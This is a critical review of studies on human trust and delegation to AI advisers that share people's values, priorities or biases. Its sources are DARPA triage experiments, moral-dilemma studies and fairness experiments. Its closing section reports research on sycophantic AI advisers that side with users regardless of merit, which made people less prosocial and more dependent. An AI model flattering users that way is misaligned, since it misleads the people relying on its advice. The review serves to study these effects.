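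Smith and colleagues describe this as being 1.87 times as likely to give a higher rating, but 1.87 is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities. If 40% of participants agreed that a mismatched adviser was trustworthy, an odds ratio of 1.87 would mean that about 55% agreed for a matched one, which is 1.4 times as many.

Two features of the study may have inflated the effect. Some of the statements participants rated were about how well the adviser's approach to decisions matched their own. People will agree more with such statements after seeing an adviser copy their choice, whether or not they would depend on it, so part of the measured "trust" may be recognition of the match. The popularity of some options also remains a problem, because the statistical model accounts for some scenarios being rated higher than others but not for one option within a scenario being more popular.

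The study mainly aimed to find out what explanations add. Smith and colleagues expected them to raise trust and treat that hypothesis as supported because trust was lowest without them, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (odds ratio 0.64, p = .10). They also conclude that explanations helped most when participants already agreed with the adviser. Testing this requires an interaction term, which measures whether the effect of a match differs between the explanation conditions. Neither interaction term was close to significant (p = .89 and .36).

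The estimates lean in the opposite direction. The table combines the published coefficients to give the odds of a higher trust rating in each condition, relative to the odds for a mismatched adviser whose explanation participants had to click a button to see.

| Explanation | Choices differ | Choices match |
|---|---|---|
| Behind a button | 1.00 | 1.87 |
| Displayed | 0.94 | 1.86 |
| None | 0.64 | 1.68 |

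Showing an explanation multiplied the odds by about 1.5 when the choices differed but by only 1.1 when they matched, so on these figures explanations had a larger effect when people disagreed with the adviser. The raw correlations are mixed. Among Reddit users, the link between matching and trust was somewhat stronger with explanations (0.18) than without them (0.12), as the researchers' conclusion would predict, but among Mechanical Turk users it was slightly weaker (0.25 against 0.27). The study provides no reliable evidence about how explanations and agreement combine.

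Because the model includes interactions, the headline odds ratio of 1.87 describes the effect of a match in the button condition only. The corresponding estimates are about 2.0 with explanations displayed and about 2.6 with none. All three are above 1, which supports the basic finding that people trusted advisers more when the choices matched.

### Later results with military medics

The largest published effects from the programme come from McVay and colleagues, who recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii. Fifty-two were combat medics, and most of the rest were emergency technicians, nurses and physician assistants. The team reports results for 64 of them. The team replaced Volume of Life and Quality of Life with four other attributes: merit focus, affiliation focus, the priority medics give to their own safety, and whether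 they search for more casualties or stay with the ones they have.

Alignment predicted trust about equally well whether the advisers were matched to medics on one attribute (r = .22, p = .002) or on several (r = .23, p < .001). With 189 and 256 ratings, the study couldn't have detected a small difference between the two correlations.

These results strengthen the case for a general link because they come from different attributes than those in Cohn and colleagues' third study. They don't confirm the rescored finding for Quality of Life, which McVay and colleagues didn't test. The single-attribute correlation also pools ratings across attributes, so it could hide a split like the one in the third study, such as a clear effect for merit focus and none for personal safety. According to DARPA's *In the Moment*, one of the programme's goals is a theory that predicts delegation across domains,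 which would have to specify which attributes people care about.

Participants had to choose whether to delegate to the aligned adviser or the baseline. They chose the aligned adviser 85% of the time, which exceeds DARPA's 60% target for the first phase and equals its target for the second. With 256 choices from 64 people, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points if all the choices are independent, and about 9 if each person always chose the same way. In both cases the result is well above the 60% target, but it doesn't establish that the true rate is at least 85%.

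The 85% is hard to reconcile with the trust ratings. Alignment and trust had a correlation of 0.23, so if both scores follow a bell curve, the better-aligned adviser would get the higher of two randomly chosen ratings only about 57% of the time. Part of the gap arises because some people rate every adviser generously, which can't affect a choice between two advisers. But even if generosity accounted for half of the variation in ratings, removing its effect would raise the 57% only to about 60%.

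One explanation is that comparing two advisers directly reveals small preferences that separate ratings miss. A medic who would give both advisers the same score may still lean slightly towards one, and if she does so every time, her forced choices will show a consistent preference. Another is that participants disliked the baseline for reasons unrelated to their own priorities, perhaps because its decisions seemed erratic. But McVay and colleagues found that the preference for the aligned adviser grew with its alignment score (odds ratio 2.75, p < .001), which a uniform dislike of the baseline wouldn't produce. Both explanations may be partly right, but the 85% doesn't measure how strongly medics preferred the aligned adviser.

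Other publications from the programme report similar conclusions. *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025), in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, also concerns medical triage and links alignment to both trust and delegation. Summerville, Marti and colleagues (2025) present their work in *A Proof-of-Concept Validation of Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes for Trustworthy AI* as a first validation of the idea. Kitware, which built some of the advisers, says they earned higher trust ratings than the baseline in the first phase. These are not independent replications, because all the work belongs to one programme with a shared set of tools, and some of the researchers overlap. Amy Summerville and Alice Leung, for example, worked on both the proof-of-concept paper and McVay and colleagues' presentation.

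The British trials of October 2025 could provide a more independent test. Dstl measured merit focus, affiliation focus, and the priority given to quality and quantity of life, so its data cover both attributes from Cohn and colleagues' third study and two of McVay and colleagues' four. Dstl's March 2026 account describes the trials but gives no results. If the British analysts settled their scoring in advance, their data could show whether the Quality of Life effect is real.

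### When people know the adviser is a machine

The military participants didn't know that an AI had made the decisions, so their answers can't show how an AI label would affect delegation. Lee's 2024 master's thesis at Arizona State University, *Influence of Goal Alignment on Delegation Decisions to Human and Automated Collaborators*, gives some indication. Lee randomly assigned 132 people, mostly recruited from a university, to a collaborator described as either human or automated, with either aligned or misaligned goals. All the collaborators were fictional, and Lee fixed their recommendations in advance.

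Participants played a primary care physician who could treat only 13 of 20 patients. Each patient had 1 to 5 points in each of three categories, which were profit, the relationship with the clinic, and the severity of the condition. Participants were told to collect as many points as possible while keeping the relationship total at least 10 points above the profit total. The clinic would lose 10% of its clients for every point they fell short. After selecting patients, participants saw the point totals of the collaborator's selection and could either keep their own selection or switch to the collaborator's.

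When the collaborator's goals were aligned, 39 of 66 participants accepted its selection, compared with none of 66 when its goals were misaligned. This is the starkest result in this literature, but it probably has little to do with shared values. The misaligned collaborator collected the same overall total as the aligned one but missed the 10-point target, so anyone who accepted its selection would have incurred the penalty. Participants had a good reason to reject it even if they didn't care about its goals. In the triage studies, by contrast, researchers chose cases in which either option was defensible.

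Lee matched the aligned collaborator to the goals in the instructions, but 42 of the 132 participants pursued goals of their own, so it wasn't fully aligned with them. Most of the 42 put the sickest patients first, and several said that anyone working in healthcare should. This mismatch may help explain why 27 people turned down the aligned collaborator.

Among participants with an aligned collaborator, 24 accepted a human's selection and 15 accepted an automated system's. Lee compared the two counts and found no significant difference (p = .15), but that test leaves out the participants who refused. If each of the four groups had 33 members, the acceptance rates were 73% and 45%, and a test that includes the refusals gives a p-value between .02 and .05, depending on the version used. This is some evidence that people delegate less to a machine than to a person who gives the same advice.

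The interviews suggest that some participants accepted the human's selection to spare the collaborator's feelings or help their career. They also expected to be able to discuss the reasoning with a human, which few thought possible with a machine. Ten participants had already found the best selection, so accepting an aligned collaborator's answer would not have changed their score. Four of the six paired with a human accepted it anyway, but only one of the four paired with a machine did. This sample is tiny, but the result fits the other answers.

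If medics respond in the same way, hiding the AI label may have raised the overall willingness to delegate in the military studies. Lee's data can't resolve whether it also changed the effect of alignment, because nobody accepted a misaligned collaborator of either kind, so the label could make no difference there.

### How large the effect is

The table lists the results that can be compared numerically. The correlation for Smith and colleagues comes from a standard conversion of their odds ratio and assumes equal numbers of matched and mismatched ratings.

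| Source | Participants | What they did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | 263 laypeople | Rated trust | Odds ratio 1.87 (r ≈ .17) |
| McVay and colleagues, one attribute | 63 military medical staff | Rated trust | r = .22 |
| McVay and colleagues, several attributes | 64 military medical staff | Rated trust | r = .23 |
| McVay and colleagues, several attributes | 64 military medical staff | Chose between aligned and baseline | 85% chose aligned |
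| Lee | 132, mostly from a university | Accepted or refused a selection | 59% aligned, 0% misaligned |

The three trust results are similar despite differences in the participants, attributes and scoring method. This is the most encouraging feature of the evidence for DARPA's hypothesis, because it suggests that a match raises trust, and not only among laypeople who can't judge triage for themselves.

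The effect is also small. A correlation of 0.22 means that alignment accounts for about 5% of the variation in trust ratings. The rest reflects other factors, including how trusting people are in general, how competent each adviser seemed, and errors in measuring alignment and trust. Each alignment score rests on only a few probes, so the true correlation is probably stronger than the measured one. If half the variation in the scores were noise, for example, the true correlation would be about 0.31, and alignment would still account for only about 10% of the variation in trust.

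The delegation results look much larger, but they depend on the options participants had. It is easier for people to prefer an aligned adviser to a baseline than to hand over a decision they could make themselves. Lee's participants could make their own selection, and they kept it 41% of the time even when the collaborator was aligned. Because the two figures come from such different tasks, the wording of the choice may not be the only reason for the gap.

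The military studies lack a human comparison. DARPA originally planned to include a human triage professional as a control, alongside the aligned and baseline algorithms. McVay and colleagues' participants rated only AI decision-makers, so the results can show that medics trust one AI more than another, but not whether they trust the best of them as much as a colleague. McVay and de Visser (2025), in *Challenges and Choices when Evaluating Alignment in Human-AI Systems*, add that evaluators need to establish whether aligned systems are better, as well as whether users trust them more. A human comparison would help with both, because a commander deciding whether to hand triage to an AI would usually be choosing between the AI and a person.

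## Separating agreement on the decision from agreement on the reasons

The medics in the triage experiments judged their advisers by choices alone. When an adviser chose to treat the same casualty first, the medic couldn't tell whether it did so because the casualty was more likely to live or because he belonged to the medic's unit. The medic would notice the difference only in a later case where those two reasons favour different casualties. An adviser can also start from the medic's priorities and reach a decision the medic rejects.

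Park and colleagues call these two kinds of agreement decision alignment and reason alignment, and tested which of them people look for in an AI adviser. DARPA partly funded the work, but the study did not involve medics or casualties. Its 121 participants, all from the US or the UK, read everyday dilemmas about jobs, friends and money.

### How the advisers were built

Participants first filled in a 21-item values questionnaire, rating on a six-point scale how much they resembled the person in each description. The questionnaire is based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, which arranges values in a circle with conflicting ones opposite each other. Concern for others (benevolence and universalism) is opposite personal success (achievement and power), and independence (self-direction and stimulation) is opposite stability and custom (security, conformity and tradition).

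The researchers needed dilemmas in which opposing values favoured different options. They started with 200 from MoReBench, a collection of moral dilemmas with expert notes on the values in tension. Two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, independently named the value behind each option. The models placed the same 39 dilemmas on the same axis of the circle and chose the same pair of values for 37. Both rated the fit as high for 25 of these, and both classified 18 of the 25 as everyday situations on which reasonable people could disagree. An automated check of the advice written for those 18 left 12 dilemmas. Human annotators examined 11 of them, and the researchers kept eight.

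GPT-5.5 found opposing values in only 57 of the 200 dilemmas, and Claude found them in 49. The others mostly involved more similar values, such as care for one person and fairness to everyone. The team excluded them because two arguments for the same option would be hard to tell apart.

GPT-5.5 wrote four replies to each dilemma, one for each pairing of decision and value. In the dilemma about a friend's party, the friend, Maya, is anxious about it, and the user is burned out and behind on a work presentation. The table shows each reply's role for participants who ranked benevolence higher and for those who ranked achievement higher.

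| Reply | Benevolence ranked higher | Achievement ranked higher |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the party, because a close friend needs your support | Fully aligned | Not shown |
| Go to the party, because handling both commitments shows discipline and builds your reputation | Decision only | Reasons only |
| Stay home, because you can't be a warm friend when you are exhausted | Reasons only | Decision only |
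| Stay home, because the presentation is a test of your competence | Not shown | Fully aligned |

Each adviser kept its role for a given participant through all eight dilemmas.

An ordinary chatbot would not have produced this set of replies. A chatbot that recommends the party will normally appeal to friendship, so its decision and its reasons vary together. Separating them requires replies that use ambition to argue for going to the party and friendship to argue for staying at home. GPT-5.5 wrote these crossed replies under instructions to keep to the assigned value throughout and never concede the other one. A chatbot may also not recommend either option. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, reused answers that ChatGPT had given in December 2022 because later versions no longer took a side in the dilemma they were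 studying.

Annotators who didn't know the intended labels then read the replies and identified the decision and the value in each. A reply passed if at least 85% of answers were correct on both, and if the success rate on values differed by no more than five percentage points between annotators who shared the reply's value and those who didn't. Annotators identified the decision 98% of the time. For the value, Park and colleagues report 94% overall, 92% for replies whose value naturally supports the decision, and 88% for crossed replies. All three rates are high, but they can't all describe the same judgments, because the overall rate would have to lie between the other two.

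Annotators had more trouble telling two replies apart when both recommended the same thing. On a scale from 1 (same reason) to 5 (clearly different reasons), they gave these pairs an average of 3.02, and only 24% of their ratings were 4 or 5. The language model used for the automated check had rated every pair in the final set at least 4. This is a weakness in the design, because the fully aligned adviser and the decision-only adviser differed only in their reasons.

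### What participants chose

Participants read the three replies to each dilemma side by side and said which adviser they would want to ask if they faced a similar decision. They chose the reasons-only adviser 40% of the time, the fully aligned adviser 31% and the decision-only adviser 29%. The reasons-only adviser led the fully aligned one by 8.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 13.7) and the decision-only one by 10.1 points (3.9 to 16.2). The 1.9-point gap between the other two could easily be due to chance.

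Participants most often chose an adviser that recommended the option their values opposed. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want to hear an alternative, as from a devil's advocate, if it appeals to values they hold. They add that they measured only which adviser people chose, so they can't tell whether anyone was looking for another perspective or reconsidered a decision.

A study of kidney allocation offers some support for this idea. In *How does Value Similarity affect Human Reliance in AI-Assisted Ethical Decision Making?*, Narayanan, Yu and colleagues (2023) gave people recommendations from an AI with similar or dissimilar values. Participants changed more decisions overall with the dissimilar AI, but when they disagreed with the AI, they switched more often if its values were similar to theirs. People may therefore take disagreement more seriously when it comes from a like-minded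 adviser.

*Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) appears to conflict with this result. Participants discussed topics with AI models and rated those that shared their opinions as more competent, trustworthy, warm and persuasive. The two findings may be compatible if participants would often have made a different decision from the one Park's team called aligned.

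### A simpler explanation

The researchers inferred the aligned decision from the questionnaire instead of asking participants what they would do. They acknowledge that a person's choice may depend on several values and on circumstances the questionnaire doesn't cover. The questionnaire also measures values coarsely, with about two questions for each. For about a third of participants, the scores for the competing values differed by less than 1.04 points on average.

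Participants may therefore have simply chosen an adviser that recommended their own decision, regardless of its reasons. Suppose everyone did this, and the questionnaire correctly predicted a participant's decision 60% of the time. In those cases, two advisers would recommend the participant's decision, and random choice between them would give each 30% of all choices. In the other 40% of cases, only the reasons-only adviser would recommend it, so that adviser would get the full 40%. The predicted split of 30, 30 and 40 is within one percentage point of the observed 31, 29 and 40.

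More generally, if the questionnaire is right in a share *q* of cases, the fully aligned and decision-only advisers each get *q*/2 and the reasons-only adviser gets 1 − *q*, so the reasons-only adviser comes first whenever *q* is below two thirds. The main result is therefore compatible with participants always wanting an adviser that shares their decision, which is nearly the opposite of the researchers' interpretation. The matching numbers don't prove this account, since a mixture of motives could produce the same split.

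An accuracy of 60% is plausible for these dilemmas. Because 88% of participants ranked concern for others above personal success, the questionnaire would usually predict that they would play the piano unpaid at a friend's fundraiser. But in that dilemma the friend pays her other performers, and the pianist would lose a paid engagement. Many people who care about their friends would still ask for a fee. The researchers could estimate the true accuracy from existing data, because the annotators completed the questionnaire and also said what they would do in each dilemma. The paper does not report how often the questionnaire's predictions matched those answers.

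Participants' explanations also suggest that they didn't see the advisers as intended. Ninety-five explained their overall preference in writing. The most common explanation, given by 31, was that the adviser fitted their own views. Of these, nine preferred the fully aligned adviser, 12 the decision-only adviser and 10 the reasons-only adviser. The counts partly depend on how many people preferred each adviser, but participants who strongly sensed the intended alignment should have favoured the fully aligned one.

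Eighteen people praised their adviser as balanced or fair, and 16 of them had chosen one of the two advisers that gave crossed replies. A crossed reply recommends one side's option while appealing to the other side's value, so the adviser may seem to have considered both sides. Participants could find that attractive whether or not they share the value the reply appeals to.

Recording the participant's decision before showing any advice would settle what counts as agreement. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) does this with personal finance problems that have two equally good solutions. When a participant picks one, the AI either confirms it or recommends the other. The researchers therefore control whether the AI agrees with the participant's actual choice, and the participant's skill doesn't affect agreement. Park's team could do the same by asking participants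 what they would do in each dilemma and then assigning the replies. As in the triage studies, however, committing to a choice first may affect how people judge the advice.

### The missing fourth adviser

The experiment did not include an adviser that differed from the participant on both the decision and the reasons, as a full design would have. It therefore allows only two comparisons in which a single factor varies. The fully aligned and decision-only advisers differ only in their reasons, and participants chose them about equally often. The fully aligned and reasons-only advisers differ only in their decisions, and participants preferred the one whose decision opposed their own.

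The reasons-only and decision-only advisers differ in both their reasons and their decisions. The reasons-only adviser's 10.1-point lead seems to show the value of shared reasons, but it could also come from the opposing decision or from the combination. Park and colleagues recognise this, saying the result may reflect a liking for alternatives argued from one's own values rather than a general preference for matching reasons.

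The researchers had already written the missing reply for every dilemma. For someone who ranks benevolence higher, it recommends staying at home because the presentation is a test of competence. Showing all four replies would help distinguish the explanations. If people choose only by decision and the questionnaire is right 60% of the time, the two advisers recommending the value-favoured option would get 30% each and the other two 20% each. If people want alternatives argued from their own values, the reasons-only adviser should clearly beat the new one, although both recommend the same option.

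### Changing only the reasons

In *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?*, Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026) isolated the effect of reasons more directly. Their 167 participants first made predictions without help, which the researchers used to estimate the criteria each person relied on. Participants then made 50 predictions with an AI whose advice stayed the same while its explanation varied. The criteria highlighted in the explanation ranged from the AI's own to the participant's, with three mixtures in between. Participants didn't know the explanations were being adjusted.

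When the explanation was at least three-quarters of the way towards their own criteria, participants agreed with the AI significantly more often when predicting whether a person earned over $50,000 a year and whether someone would want another date. In the third task, predicting whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, agreement didn't change significantly, but trust and satisfaction still rose.

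These results suggest that shared reasons can matter, and they cast some doubt on the small difference between Park's fully aligned and decision-only advisers. Yang's team took the criteria from each participant's own decisions on the same kind of task, while Park's team used general values. Park's participants may also have missed the difference between the reasons, as many annotators did. The studies also measured different things, and someone may follow advice more readily without preferring to ask that adviser again.

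An explanation can also have little influence on whether people accept a moral verdict. Krügel and colleagues showed 1,269 people advice on whether to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. When ChatGPT recommended pushing him, 70% of participants judged pushing him right if the advice included an argument and 77% if it didn't. When ChatGPT advised against it, the figures were 27% and 23%. Participants' judgments largely followed the verdict, and adding an argument made no significant difference. The researchers suggest that people facing a painful choice welcome any advice that helps them escape it.

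In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) used less extreme dilemmas between self-interest and helping others. They similarly found that advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none, although absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive. They distinguish deferring to an adviser, which means accepting a view because the adviser holds it, from being convinced by the reasons. Their participants seemed to defer as long as the particular answer looked good enough.

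Neither study varied whether the reasons matched the participant's values, so neither contradicts Yang's result. But if many people read an argument only to check that it isn't absurd, its underlying values will affect only those who read more closely. People may read more closely when the subject is their own values. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026) describes a study in which 20 participants judged AI-generated versions of themselves as much by how the AI justified its answers as by the answers themselves.

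All these experiments deal with an adviser's stated reasons, which don't have to describe what produced its recommendation. In Park's experiment they couldn't, because the researchers fixed the decision first and then had a model write an argument for it. Yang's team likewise kept the AI's predictions the same and changed only the explanations. When they revealed this afterwards, 71.8% of participants objected to such adjustments in high-stakes settings. A stated reason helps predict an adviser's later decisions only if the adviser will act on that reason.

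### From asking to letting it act

After the eight dilemmas, Park and colleagues asked participants how they would use the same advisers for new tasks. For each of six tasks, such as apologising to a friend, dividing $1,000 among charities or choosing which job applicants should advance, participants said which adviser they would consult and which they would allow to act. They also read messages from five friends who wanted advice, and chose between writing a reply themselves and letting an adviser draft one for them to edit. The table gives refusals as a share of all choices, and each adviser's share of the rest.

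| Role | Refused all | Fully aligned | Decision only | Reasons only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about a dilemma | Not an option | 31% | 29% | 40% |
| Consult, personal tasks | 11% | 41% | 30% | 29% |
| Consult, tasks affecting others | 13% | 34% | 30% | 36% |
| Draft a reply | 27% | 38% | 32% | 29% |
| Act, personal tasks | 37% | 34% | 33% | 33% |
| Act, tasks affecting others | 40% | 32% | 34% | 34% |

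The researchers report that, among the 114 people who accepted an adviser for at least one new task, preferences shifted by 12.9 points from the reasons-only adviser towards the fully aligned one (95% confidence interval 5.0 to 20.6). The reasons-only adviser led by 6.9 points on the dilemmas and the fully aligned adviser led by 6.0 points on the new tasks, so the shift is the sum of the two leads. The second lead could be due to chance (confidence interval −2.6 to 14.6). If people had chosen at random on the new tasks, the first lead would have disappeared, which would have produced just over half of the shift.

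The result is therefore better evidence that people stopped preferring the reasons-only adviser than that they started to prefer the fully aligned one. When participants chose which adviser to let act, each adviser got close to a third of the choices, about what guessing would produce. Participants may have had little to go on, because they didn't see what any adviser would do in the new tasks. The simpler explanation above would also predict this, since people who choose an adviser by its recommendation can't do so when the recommendation is hidden.

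When the role changed, the tasks were also new, the replies were hidden, and participants could now refuse. They could also open a recap, which the instructions described as showing what each adviser had decided. If the recap reminded people of the decisions more than the reasons, it could have moved them towards advisers that shared their decisions, even if the role made no difference. The researchers say they can't attribute the shift to greater autonomy alone.

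The increase in refusals from consulting (12%) to acting (38%) is more certain, with a confidence interval of 19.8 to 32.2 percentage points. Drafting (27%) involved different situations, so it is less certain that its refusal rate falls between the two. The consult and act questions also appeared together on one screen, which may have widened the gap by prompting participants to answer them differently.

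Separate groups avoid that problem, and *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) reports such a comparison. Of 302 participants, 153 considered an AI that makes sure moral rules are followed, and 149 considered one that makes moral decisions. Preference for the AI averaged 46.9 in the first group and 34.5 in the second, a modest but statistically significant difference. These roles differ from Park's, but the result supports the idea that people's acceptance of an AI depends on what it is supposed to do.

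The refusals can't show how much alignment matters for delegation, because every adviser offered matched the participant's measured decision, reasons, or both. Participants might have refused a fully misaligned adviser far more often, or about as often if they objected to delegating the task at all. The choices were also hypothetical, so participants risked nothing by accepting an adviser and saved no work by delegating.

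## What happens when a like-minded adviser is wrong or biased

A medic who trusts an adviser because it shares her priorities will probably follow it more often, including when it misjudges a wound. The triage experiments couldn't detect this problem because the researchers chose cases in which either option was defensible. The experiments can show that alignment makes people more willing to rely on an adviser, but not whether that reliance is justified.

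To test what happens when a like-minded adviser is wrong or biased, researchers need a task with a correct answer, or at least a standard for judging whether a decision is fair. They must also be able to set the adviser's accuracy and its similarity to the participant separately.

### Setting accuracy and similarity separately

The natural design crosses two levels of accuracy with two levels of similarity. Similarity could be defined by shared priorities, since defining it by matching answers would tie it to accuracy. Participants would first see the adviser's choices in contested cases, to learn its priorities. The same adviser would then answer questions of fact, such as which of two patients will deteriorate sooner.

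| | Adviser usually right | Adviser usually wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shares the participant's priorities | Do people accept good advice more readily? | Do people follow a like-minded adviser into error? |
| Has opposing priorities | Do people reject good advice because they dislike the adviser's values? | How often do people accept bad advice without the pull of similarity? |

*More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment on advice from several AIs at once, uses two measures that suit this design. When participants' first answers differ from the AI's, the measures are how often they switch to the AI's answer if it is correct, and how often they keep their own correct answer if the AI is wrong. If similarity helps people use advice well, neither rate should fall. If it just makes them more compliant, the first will rise and the second will fall.

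Extra compliance can raise or lower a participant's accuracy, depending on how accurate the adviser is. In a yes-or-no task, when the participant and adviser disagree, exactly one of them is right. Suppose the adviser is right in a share *q* of disagreements, and the participant switches in a share *s* of them, regardless of who is right. The participant's final answer is then correct in a share *sq* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *q*) of disagreements. If similarity raises switching from 30% to 50% and the adviser is right in 70% of disagreements, the participant's accuracy on them rises from 42% to 50%. If the adviser is right in only 30%, accuracy falls from 58% to 50%. The adviser is right in more than half of disagreements exactly when it is more accurate overall than the participant, so extra compliance helps only in that case.

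A like-minded adviser may also make the same mistakes as the participant. Suppose the participant is right 70% of the time and the adviser 80%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 6% of cases, so a participant who always knew when to switch could reach 94%. If the adviser errs only where the participant does, both are wrong in 20% of cases, so the participant could reach at most 80%. The participant also gets no warning of these shared errors, because the two agree.

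In the kidney-allocation experiment by Narayanan and colleagues, people's greater willingness to switch to a like-minded AI's choice didn't depend on seeing the AI as similar to themselves; the values shown in its recommendations were enough. People may therefore not realise why they are deferring to the AI, which would make the effect harder for them to correct. The experiment can't show whether the switches improved decisions, because kidney allocation has no agreed correct answers to compare them with.

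### Matching confidence in a card game

In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) used a task with a correct answer and varied a different kind of alignment, between the AI's confidence and the participant's. They recruited 703 people to play 24 rounds of a card game. In each round, the program showed 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black cards and picked one card at random from the pile. Participants said how confident they were that the card was red and guessed its colour. They then saw the AI's probability of red and could revise both answers. They gained a point, worth £0.12, for a correct final guess and lost one for a wrong guess.

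The AI was equally accurate in the three main groups. Each probability it gave applied to two piles, one redder than that figure and one less red by the same amount, so its figures were right on average. The groups differed in the cards they saw. One group saw an unbiased sample. For the second, the program exaggerated the difference between the two piles by favouring red cards from the redder pile and black cards from the other. For the third, it favoured black cards from the redder pile and red cards from the other.

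This reversal is what the researchers mean by poor alignment. Suppose the AI gives 55% for two piles, one 65% red and the other 45% red. A participant in the third group may see mostly black cards from the first pile and mostly red cards from the second. To guess both correctly, she would have to bet on red when she was less confident of red and on black when she was more confident, which no sensible player would do. The alignment error in this example is 0.65 − 0.45 = 0.20. The general measure, the maximum alignment error, is

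MAE = max [P(red | *a*, *h*) − P(red | *a*′, *h*′)], over all *a* ≤ *a*′ and *h* ≤ *h*′

where *a* and *a*′ are the AI's confidence in two situations and *h* and *h*′ are the participant's. The error is large if red is much more likely in a situation where neither party is more confident of it. It was 0.06 with unbiased cards, 0.10 with exaggerated differences and 0.20 with reversed ones.

Participants whose first guess was wrong were at least 15 percentage points more likely to end with the best guess, the pile's majority colour, if they were in one of the two better-aligned groups rather than the poorly aligned group. But the AI also led some participants in the better-aligned groups to abandon a correct first guess.

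The 15-point difference may overstate the effect of alignment. The groups saw different cards, so their first guesses were wrong on different piles, and the AI's figure may have been more informative about some piles than others. A fourth group allows a cleaner comparison, because it saw cards biased in the same way as the poorly aligned group's, but the researchers adjusted the AI's figures to account for each participant's stated confidence. They based the adjustment on data from 302 of the 703 participants, who weren't part of the comparison. It reduced the maximum error from 0.20 to 0.12 and raised the chance of ending with the best guess by only about two percentage points. The evidence for that gain was strong when the first guess was right and weak when it was wrong.

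Alignment in the card game concerns how well the participant's and the AI's confidence combine, not shared values, since every player wants to guess the right colour. An AI whose figure was always 20 points below the participant's could have no alignment error, provided that red became more likely whenever both figures rose. Cohn and colleagues cite 2025 work by the same two researchers when they argue that military AI should align with operators' values and decision-making styles. The card game supports only the narrower claim that people use advice better when their own confidence and the adviser's can be combined sensibly.

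### Advisers that share a gender bias

*It's only fair when I think it's fair* (Zipperling, Deck and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the two-by-two design by holding the adviser's accuracy constant and varying a bias that participants might share. It reports two experiments, each with 140 laypeople from the United States. Participants decided which applicants were eligible for credit in one experiment and predicted which convicts would reoffend within two years in the other. For each of ten people, participants gave a first answer, saw an AI's recommendation and then made a final decision.

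The researchers randomly assigned participants to a gendered or an ungendered AI. In the credit task, the gendered AI accepted 60% of men and 20% of women, while the ungendered one accepted 40% of each. Both were right 80% of the time. The researchers defined fairness as demographic parity, meaning equal acceptance rates for men and women.

Alignment depended on the participant's first decisions as well as on the AI. The researchers measured it in two ways:

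Acceptance-rate alignment = 1 − ½(|difference for men| + |difference for women|)

Gender-gap alignment = 1 − ½|AI's gap − participant's gap|

The differences in the first formula are between the AI's and the participant's acceptance rates. A gap is the acceptance rate for men minus the rate for women.

In both experiments, participants with higher acceptance-rate alignment rated the AI as fairer and overrode it less. According to the published coefficients, a 0.1 increase in this alignment multiplied the odds of a higher fairness rating by about 1.4 in the credit task and 2.8 in the reoffending task. Gender-gap alignment predicted fairness ratings only in the reoffending task. Zipperling and colleagues conclude that people tend to see an AI as fair when its bias matches their own, and that they are likely to override even a formally fair AI when the biases don't match.

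The evidence on overriding is weaker than this suggests, because acceptance-rate alignment also reflects how lenient people are. The ungendered AI accepts two of five men and two of five women. A participant who accepts four of each also has no gender gap, so the two have a gender-gap alignment of 1 but an acceptance-rate alignment of only 0.6. Gender-gap alignment isolates the bias, and it didn't significantly predict overriding in either experiment.

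Acceptance-rate alignment and overriding are also linked by arithmetic. The lenient participant accepts eight of the ten people and the AI accepts four, so they must disagree about at least four. With equal numbers of men and women, the smallest possible share of disagreements is 1 minus the acceptance-rate alignment. Zipperling and colleagues measured reliance by how often final decisions agreed with the AI's recommendations, so someone who ignored the AI completely would seem to override it more often when alignment was poor.

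Fair recommendations can still lead to unfair decisions if people don't follow them. Suppose a loan officer would accept three of five men and one of five women, and an AI recommends two of each. If the officer ignores the AI, the gap in acceptance rates remains 40 percentage points. In both experiments, the less a participant's initial gender gap resembled the AI's, the further the final decisions were from the AI's level of fairness. *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) had already proposed a remedy called compliance-robust fairness, which guarantees fair outcomes whichever recommendations people follow.

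### Advisers built to agree

A synthetic adviser with fixed priorities will sometimes disagree even with a like-minded participant. A sycophantic AI tends to take the user's side regardless of what it is, so it has no decision style of its own that researchers could match to a participant's. Experiments with sycophantic advisers test what happens when agreement doesn't depend on shared priorities.

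In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people discussed a situation from their own lives with an AI over eight exchanges. The researchers instructed the sycophantic version to treat the user's actions as reasonable, justified and morally acceptable. They found that this version made people less inclined to act for others' benefit and more dependent on the AI.

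People may also come to prefer such advice over time. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a three-week study in which 1,364 participants discussed personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or used no AI. The gap between people's inclination to ask an AI for advice and their inclination to ask close friends and family was smaller in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group, by a modest 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. Feeling understood by the AI statistically accounted for 59% of this effect, while greater certainty didn't seem to explain it. If people return to an adviser because it makes them feel understood, its mistakes may do little to deter them.

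*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes a design that can test whether agreement leads people to wrong answers. The researchers asked 557 participants to discover a rule with help from an AI whose feedback tended either to confirm or to disconfirm their current idea. They recorded whether participants found the rule and how their confidence changed. They predicted that confirming feedback would raise confidence more than disconfirming feedback, even among participants who never found the rule. Those participants would then be trusting a wrong answer.

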